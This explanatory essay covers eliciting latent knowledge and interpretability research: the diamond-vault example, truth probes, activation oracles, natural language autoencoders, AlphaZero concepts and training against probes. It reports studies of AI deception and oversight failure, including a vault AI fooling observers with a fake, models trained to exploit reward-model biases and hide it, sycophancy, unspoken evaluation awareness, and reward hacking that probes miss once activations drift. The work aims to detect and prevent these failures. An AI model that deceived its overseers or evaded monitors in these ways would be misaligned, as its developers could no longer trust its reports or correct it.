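The coffee robot's owner could check its explanation by moving the laptop and watching which way the robot went. But a machine's predictions can also depend on facts that no one ever sees. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such facts. The problem is now named after their Alignment Research Center report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

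One example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's locks and other machinery, and people watch through a camera. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a perfect fake. The predicted video would still look excellent.

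The predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict that video for the right reasons. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

### Two reporters that give the same answers

People can train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, but at least two quite different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One, the direct translator, works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts it in human terms. Another, the human simulator, uses the calculations only to get the video, then works out what a person watching it would believe.

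Write x for the video and the actions, and q for the question. P′ is what the predictor infers from x in its own ontology, P is what a person would infer from x in hers, and c is a map from the predictor's ontology to the person's. (Lang and Forré hoped that such a map could be linear.) The two reporters are then

translator: Answer(q, c(P′(x)))

simulator: Answer(q, P(x))

| What happens | Translator | Simulator | Label from a person |
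|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and a corner curls up | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

Training on cases from the first three rows can't distinguish the two reporters, and adding cases from the fourth makes things worse by favouring the simulator. If 20 of 10,000 labels are mistakes of that kind, the simulator matches all 10,000 and the translator only 9,980. Careful developers would leave out cases they were unsure about, but then the two reporters tie, and nobody knows which one training will produce.

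### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test remedies with a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a possible predictor for which the method would produce a bad reporter. One coherent counterexample is enough to reject the method. They chose this harsh standard because they want a method that keeps working however capable the predictor becomes.

One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, stage a trick that would fool an observer, and label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the observer would get these cases wrong. But suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that reasons like a person but checks all 100 would get every staged case right. It would still fail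 when the vault's AI uses a trick that depends on physics no person understands.

Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, which selects the translator only if it is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole way of reasoning about the world, while the translator needs only the map c. Suppose the person's reasoning takes ten megabytes to write down. If the predictor has a variable for each object in the vault, c might take one megabyte, and the penalty would select the translator. If the predictor tracks something much further from everyday objects, c might take fifty megabytes, and the penalty would select the simulator. The simulator's size doesn't depend on the predictor, so the penalty is most likely to fail when the predictor's concepts are least like a person's. Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar problem, although Christiano and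 colleagues think that approach is more promising.

People could also compare the reporter's answers across many cases. Imagine two nights that are identical except that the fake diamond has a visible scratch on one of them. The simulator reports a theft only on the night with the scratch. With enough such pairs, people might notice that thefts seem to happen only when the camera can detect them. The counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers will pass every consistency check people can apply. This takes more work than simulating one observer, but how much depends mostly on people's model of the world, so for a complicated enough predictor it could still take less work than translating honestly. The authors say this argument is far from watertight.

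None of these counterexamples shows that a real training run would produce a simulator. They show that the proposed methods don't rule it out.

### What is a true answer if the model contains no diamonds?

The most ambitious way to get better labels would be to improve the labellers' model of the world. Developers would search for the change that lets people predict the videos best, and people would then use the improved model to label videos of even the most sophisticated tricks. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that this search works. But the best predictive model may not contain the concepts "diamond" or "thief", so people who adopted it might predict the videos very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. That leaves the problem of ontology identification, which the diamond-making agent also faced after it learned nuclear physics.

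Some mismatches are easy to bridge. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, a translator can search those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is most concerned with messier cases, in which a network's calculations don't look to a person like abstractions of any kind.

The right answer is also less obvious in such a case. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions whose answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened, and they look at why things appear normal. Suppose the predictor describes the world only as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether the chair in a room is the one that was there a minute ago. "The same chair" has no exact meaning in terms of fields, but a chair that looks the same because nothing happened to it still differs from one that looks the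 same because somebody chose a good replacement. A reporter is wrong if it gives the first explanation when the second is true, however one defines "the same chair". The same test applies to the fake diamond.

The test gives a less definite result when the person's concept is mistaken. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the machine's model includes viruses. Several guests fall ill after a party. The authors would want the machine to say that miasma was present if a virus caused the illness, because the word corresponded to something real, and to say that it was absent if someone had poisoned the guests. But they wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a clear failure of a training method, because people's idea of miasma is too vague.

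This doesn't cover the patient who wants to be rid of depression when no single thing in the machine's model matches it. Christiano and colleagues hope that plain answers will be enough to keep people safe, so they can settle the harder questions later, when they know more. That seems reasonable for protecting a vault, but it is less helpful to someone whose goal already depends on a doubtful concept.

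### Searching for truth without labels

One way around human labels is to look for a pattern that true statements have and others lack. In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried this on language models. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

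(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, and two probabilities of 0.5 score 0.25. The formula uses no labels, yet the probe often separated true statements from false ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that models often hold knowledge before they reliably express it.

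In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that many other properties also satisfy the formula. Suppose half the questions happen to end with the word "banana". A probe gets a perfect score if it gives "yes" a probability of 1 for those questions and 0 for the rest, and does the reverse for "no". When the researchers added distracting words like this to the prompts, the method often found the distraction instead of the truth. The property "a person would say yes" also fits the required pattern, so the formula doesn't distinguish the translator from the simulator.

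### Asking a model about activations

Most recent work gives up on finding a formula for truth and trains a language model to read activations and talk about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this as follows:

1. Run the target model on some text and copy its activations v from one layer.
2. Give a second copy of the model a question, with placeholders where the activations should go. At each placeholder, replace the copy's own activation h with h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, which adds v after scaling it to the size of h.
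3. Train the copy, now called an activation oracle, to answer about a million questions with known answers. Some ask about instructions in the target's prompt, some ask whether a text is positive or true, and some ask for the words just before or after the activations.

The researchers tested the oracles on models in which other researchers had planted secrets. One set of models would help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word was not in the text available to the oracle, and the oracle had never been trained on activations from these models. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. The difference was smaller on another task, finding a hidden instruction, at 59% compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty.

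An oracle can answer correctly without reading the answer from the target. Activations usually contain enough information to reconstruct much of the input text, and the oracle can then answer from that text and its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that this would explain many earlier successes. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model averaged 64% whether it received activations or only the original text.

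They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and controlled which model learned about them. The table gives the range across six kinds of fact and two methods of reading activations.

| Who has learned the facts | Correct answers | What a faithful reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | Report the facts |
| Both models | 15–47% | Report the facts |
| Only the reader | 12–50% | Fail, because the target doesn't know them |

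The reader did about as well when the target knew nothing as when it knew everything. It apparently took the person's name from the activations and supplied the rest itself. This is close to what the human simulator does, but with the reader's beliefs in place of a person's. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had more varied training, did better on a similar test but still missed most of the planted facts. They recovered about 14% from open models, compared with 5% without the training, and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5.

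How researchers read the answers also matters. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, looked at an oracle that had scored 50%, no better than guessing, on a test of whether a model was being sycophantic. The oracle tended to answer "no", but when they compared the probabilities it gave to "yes", it ranked a sycophantic case above a normal one 83% of the time.

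*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence tends to be too high, so asking how sure it is doesn't help much. Bauer and colleagues instead asked for the secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. Checking for agreement filters out random guesses well, but it would not catch an oracle that gives the same wrong answer every time.

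*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on the models it will have to audit can leave the oracle unable to detect particular concepts. The vault also differs from all these tests in that its predictor produces video and may not use language. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) comes a little closer to the vault case by having a language model answer questions about the activations of an image generator.

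### Descriptions that a second model can turn back

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed most of that requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In their method, developed at Anthropic, one network turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text, and a second network uses only that text to produce an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

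The descriptions contain many errors. According to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims about a text's general theme were right 64% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, but claims about specific details were right only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions for neighbouring words.

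They also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model was using. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's system prompt rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the second network turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's internal state. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, though the model's behaviour in this set-up depended on small details of the prompt.

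Researchers can't look up whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the descriptions changed when the belief ought to change. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluations than on ordinary use, and these mentions fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. On seven evaluations, they found signs of this belief in over 5% of transcripts, although the model never expressed it in its answers. These checks support comparisons between conditions but don't establish that any single description is correct.

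In an auditing test, automated investigators had to find out why a model was misbehaving. The model's developers had trained it to exploit the known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Investigators given the descriptions sometimes found the cause without seeing any of the training data. The website Noqta reports that they succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for investigators using other tools.

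However, good reconstruction doesn't require true descriptions. Before the main training, both networks learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments that tampered with these guesses for a small Qwen model. In one version, every guess ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Training soon removed the statement, which carried no information because it was the same for every activation. In another version, Claude had to make its guesses false. The resulting pair scored 0.68 for reconstruction, almost matching a normal pair's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The normal pair's share of plausible claims was also low, falling from 21% to 7.6% during training.

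De Blanc's sealed coin had the same problem. One network can write "tails" whenever the activation means heads, and if the other decodes "tails" as heads, the reconstruction will be perfect. Only the starting guesses tie the words to their usual meanings. In the Qwen experiment, the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the score. A network trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which covers the last word, reached 0.67. Anthropic's larger models produce more accurate descriptions, but they are trained on the same objective.

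### Will ordinary training favour the translator?

These techniques may all be unnecessary. The predictor already has to work out what is happening in the vault, and a reporter that passes this on may be easier to learn than one that models a person. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, and say that many alignment optimists expect something like it.

Harris and colleagues set out the evidence for this view. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and a model trained on a large amount of text already has a concept of truth. If labels contain scattered mistakes, "say what is true" may be a simpler rule to learn than one that reproduces the mistakes. In a 2023 study led by Burns, strong models trained on the answers of weaker models corrected some of the weaker models' errors.

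The reply is that people's mistakes follow patterns. If people say "yes" whenever the video shows a diamond, a very simple rule predicts every mistake, whereas no simple rule could predict random errors. The strong models in that study also copied some of their teachers' errors. Sycophancy is a familiar example of what can result, because "agree with the user" is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward.

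Harris and colleagues try to keep the advantage of simplicity while dealing with systematic mistakes. During training, each example comes with a description of how reliable the evaluator is. Afterwards, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any it has trained with. In one test, a small Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right, and earned rewards for agreeing with wrong answers. With ordinary training, it approved 47.9% of wrong answers. When it was trained with the descriptions and then given a description of a strict evaluator, it approved 21.6% on average, though only six of the nine training runs worked well and the other three hardly changed.

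The second test was about political bias. Models trained on slanted articles gave even-handed answers 49.8% of the time. This rose to 64.8% when the training had labelled the slant and the final prompt asked for no bias. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of what was lost.

For both tasks, the model could already have learned a standard from ordinary text. The vault's developers could try describing an evaluator whom no fake can deceive. The model might connect that description to the predictor's representation of the swap, or it might answer as an extremely careful person would after watching the video. Both approaches would give the same answers in every case that people can check.

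## What if the machine has concepts that people lack?

A machine can report what it knows in human terms only if those terms exist, and the best description of a situation may use a concept that people have no word for. For example, coffee spills most when the arm's movements match the rhythm at which the liquid rocks in that cup. Physicists call this resonance, but suppose nobody had noticed it and the coffee robot had learned to track it anyway. An owner who could only say "go slowly" would wait longer for her coffee, and the robot might still spill it on her laptop, because a slow arm can also move at the wrong rhythm.

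In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where its 37th move surprised the people watching. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move was based on a general concept that people don't yet understand.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint that the journal PNAS published in 2025, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the method uses both:

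1. Collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. These positions probably involve something the program learned late.
2. Take the line of play that the search prefers and several worse lines. Record the network's internal numbers at each step, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for a worse one.
3. Find the vector v with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Keeping the total small leaves most entries at zero. (If the idea is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

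A vector of zeros meets this condition as printed, so a working version has to require some minimum difference. Suppose there are only two internal numbers. Along the preferred line they are (3, 5) and then (4, 1), and along the worse one they are (1, 5) and then (2, 1). The first number is always 2 higher on the preferred line, and the second is always the same on both. If the minimum difference is 1, the smallest vector that meets the condition is (0.5, 0). The layer that Schut and colleagues used most had 16,384 numbers.

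The researchers checked the method on concepts people had already labelled. For a set of strategic themes, the condition held for 92% of new examples. Pushing the network's internal state along a good vector also made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network used these concepts as well as representing them.

Most of the vectors from AlphaZero's own play were useless to other learners, and two filters removed them. One filter tested whether a concept could help another network. This network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in under 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

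The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. A concept can pass the novelty filter because people seldom play that way, even if they understand the idea.

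Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
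| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the puzzles before and after study may have differed in difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The student networks did have such a comparison, and they improved somewhat on random positions too.

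The concepts were less alien than one might expect. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop. The advanced pawn later makes it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen for a better position. Grandmasters know about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, but they missed that both applied here. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to how many pieces it has, and more to space and activity. In the terms used for the coffee robot, people may be missing few of AlphaZero's features, and some of the difference may lie in the weights.

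### Coining words

The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to name the concepts. That works for chess puzzles, but using a concept in an instruction requires a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that a machine lacks.

They also think new words would reduce confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A name like "sentiment-M" would remind researchers that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from ours.

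One objection to coining new words is that we already have enough, since a long description can express anything a new word can. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a language without the word "house" would be cumbersome, and that short words combine easily, as in "houseboat". Their reply seems right for concepts that people use every day. For a goal that someone states once, a paragraph would be enough, provided that somebody understands the concept well enough to write it. They acknowledge that a new word doesn't supply that understanding.

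Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to make such words. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers added a new word to the small model Gemma-3-4B and adjusted only that word's embedding until requests for "a ___ answer" produced the kind of answer in their examples. They used 2,100 examples for each word, based on 700 questions.

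Next they asked the model what the word meant. To test the definition, they substituted it for the word in the request and measured how much of the effect remained. For example, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for a "single-sentence" word averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences.

| Used in the request | Average share of the gap closed, seven concepts |
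|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long definition | 83% |
| The first synonym the model gave | 25% |
| The best synonym | 39% |

The long definitions did well partly because a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Their effectiveness also varied a lot. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the definition closed only 32% of the gap. For a word that produced wrong answers, it closed 127%, because it specified output such as random characters, which is worse than an ordinary wrong answer. A definition can therefore reproduce a word's effect without capturing its meaning.

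The oddest synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. Both models apparently give "lack" a meaning that it doesn't have for English speakers.

Most of these experiments used concepts that people can already name, such as flattery. One new word came closer to a machine concept. It stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request used the new word, and 28% of the time when it gave five examples instead.

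Later work has mostly treated new words as a way to control models. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that new words worked better than a common kind of fine-tuning when both used the same data and settings. When asked about a new word, their model occasionally answered with words it had made up. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) proposes using new words to give a model skills it can combine, without changing its weights.

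Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used a new word to make a bad behavior harder for users to trigger. They trained models on reckless advice, always with the new word in the prompt, so that the models came to associate recklessness with the word. Then they deleted the word. Typing a plain English label produced misaligned answers 32% of the time in one model trained with that label, but only 0.1% of the time when the model had been trained with the new word. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. It also hides the behavior without removing it, and attackers with access to the weights of two other models could bring part of it back.

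Models can be surprisingly good at putting learned embeddings into words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, took number sequences from a model instructed to love a certain animal. They trained a list of 128 embeddings to make an unchanged model predict those sequences, asked the model to state its instructions, and kept the sentences that fitted the data best. The result named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. But the hidden cause was an English sentence, so an English translation was certain to exist, whereas a concept like the one behind move 37 may not have one.

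### Rewards computed from internal features

A developer can also skip the word and write the goal in the model's own numbers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce false claims by the model Gemma-3-12B:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labels claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false.
2. The researchers train probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these labels, and further probes to judge whether a correction or retraction fixes the problem.
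3. When a probe flags a claim, the model being trained decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response, and the probes' score on that copy's activations becomes part of the reward.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from putting corrections into the text, which made the model more careful in the rest of its answer. For 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800 to run, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the judge. (Gemini also graded the final results, so any mistakes it makes consistently would go unnoticed.)

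In another test, the researchers used either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 to choose among 256 attempted corrections. The corrections chosen using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about which corrections were good that was missing from its ratings.

"False claim" is still a human concept with human-readable labels, but a reward can use any direction in a network, including one that nobody can name. For example, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes a reward from sparse autoencoder features and lets developers adjust each feature's weight. Developers could weight a feature they don't understand if they had some reason to trust it.

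### When training changes the feature

Suppose developers penalise the coffee robot whenever its internal feature for "near the laptop" is high. The robot can lower the penalty by keeping away from the laptop. Training can also lower it by changing the network so that the feature stays low even when the cup passes over the keyboard.

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, observed both outcomes. They trained language models directly to lower the score of a probe for harmful answers. When they kept the probe fixed, the training loss fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. When they kept updating the probe on the changing model, harmful answers became much less common. The same approach with probes for dishonesty raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

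The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Others often produced broken text. The probe had specified what to avoid but not what a good answer would be.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two instructions that developers might give a model: don't express a concept, and don't rely on it. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but shouldn't use it to score the application. The coffee robot's owner wants the second instruction to apply to the bowl. The robot has to recognise the bowl to avoid hitting it, but shouldn't choose its route based on the bowl.

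To discourage the model from relying on an unwanted concept, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. In its simplest form the penalty is λ(∇s·v)², where s is the model's score, v is the direction of the concept and λ sets the strength. TCAV calculates the quantity in brackets to test whether a concept matters. If that quantity is 0.4, as in the zebra example, the penalty is 0.16λ. The penalty is zero when a slight change in the concept does not affect the score.

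They tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, every water bird had a water background and every land bird had a land background, so the labels could not show whether the bird or the background mattered. The researchers found v from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties.

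The original probe could fail to detect the background for several reasons. If the penalised direction stayed fixed, the network moved the information to a different direction, so the researchers recalculated v every 100 steps. Some penalties led the network to stop representing the background. In a comparison with an older method that removes a concept by making its averages equal, the background remained in a form that no linear probe could read.

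For example, a network with two internal numbers could represent water as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and land as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both backgrounds average (0, 0), and no weighted sum separates them, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for water and −1 for land. In the real network, a newly trained linear probe did little better than chance at identifying the background at that layer, while a nonlinear probe was almost always right. Two layers later, linear probes could identify the background again.

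Monitoring may still be possible despite these failures. In most of the runs by Fel and colleagues, a new linear probe could still detect the concept after training. In their reward-hacking tests, the original probe stayed largely reliable when its score served only as a reward for outputs, but deteriorated substantially when training could lower the score by adjusting the activations directly.

A feature can drift even if the model never misbehaves. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a training run in which the model never cheated, but a probe often flagged it for cheating. The activations gradually shifted until these false alarms had nearly stopped. The share of real cheating that the probe could detect then fell from 89% to 48%, although the run would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the model's behaviour.

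A drifting feature is harder to repair when the concept has no human name. If a probe for harmful answers stops working, people can label new answers and train another one, but they can't label new examples of a concept that only the old network had. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a method that may help. Probes became nearly useless within 1,500 steps of further training, but a linear map plus a shift, fitted to the activations from before and after that training, restored them in all nine cases without labels. This would carry an unnamed concept over to the new network, along with any mistake in the original feature.

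Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on internal features at all. Some call this "the most forbidden technique". A comment on Neel Nanda's post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives the usual objection, that developers should keep interpretability tools out of training so the tools can serve as an independent test of whether alignment has worked. Nanda argues in the post that the technique could plausibly help a great deal with safety, and that it would be a mistake not to find out. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* adds that people may already work this way. We feel good when we learn that a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain's reward system must respond to a belief. But the essay considers it a bad idea to apply the technique to language models in the straightforward way.

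### Restrict the machine or enlarge the vocabulary?

The strongest reason to restrict machines to human concepts is that people can object to a goal only if they can understand it. Gaebler and colleagues would have had no reason to change the weight on sycophancy if that weight had been on an unnamed direction. A concept bottleneck enforces this kind of restriction, but sometimes makes the model less accurate.

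The strongest reason for people to expand their concepts is that what matters to them may depend on things they have no concept of. For example, people who blame flu on miasma would ask a machine to clear the air of smells. A machine limited to their concepts would do that and ignore the viruses, so they would still fall ill even though they had read and approved the goal. Hewitt and colleagues expect such gaps to widen as machines become more capable than people, which seems likely in fields where people are still confused.

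For many goals, designers don't have to choose. They can limit the machine's reward to concepts people have and still let it use its own concepts to make predictions. The coffee robot can use resonance to predict spills while its goal remains a dry laptop. Its owner doesn't need to understand resonance, because she can see whether the laptop is wet. This stops working when people can't check the outcome, as with the perfect fake in the vault. Someone then has to learn the machine's concept or trust a translation of it.

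Learning a machine's concept may be difficult. The participants in the chess study were some of the best players in the world, and the study used only concepts that another network had already learned. If machine concepts in medicine or engineering are similar, a few specialists might learn them and everyone else would rely on the specialists, just as most people who ask for a flu vaccine rely on experts who understand viruses.
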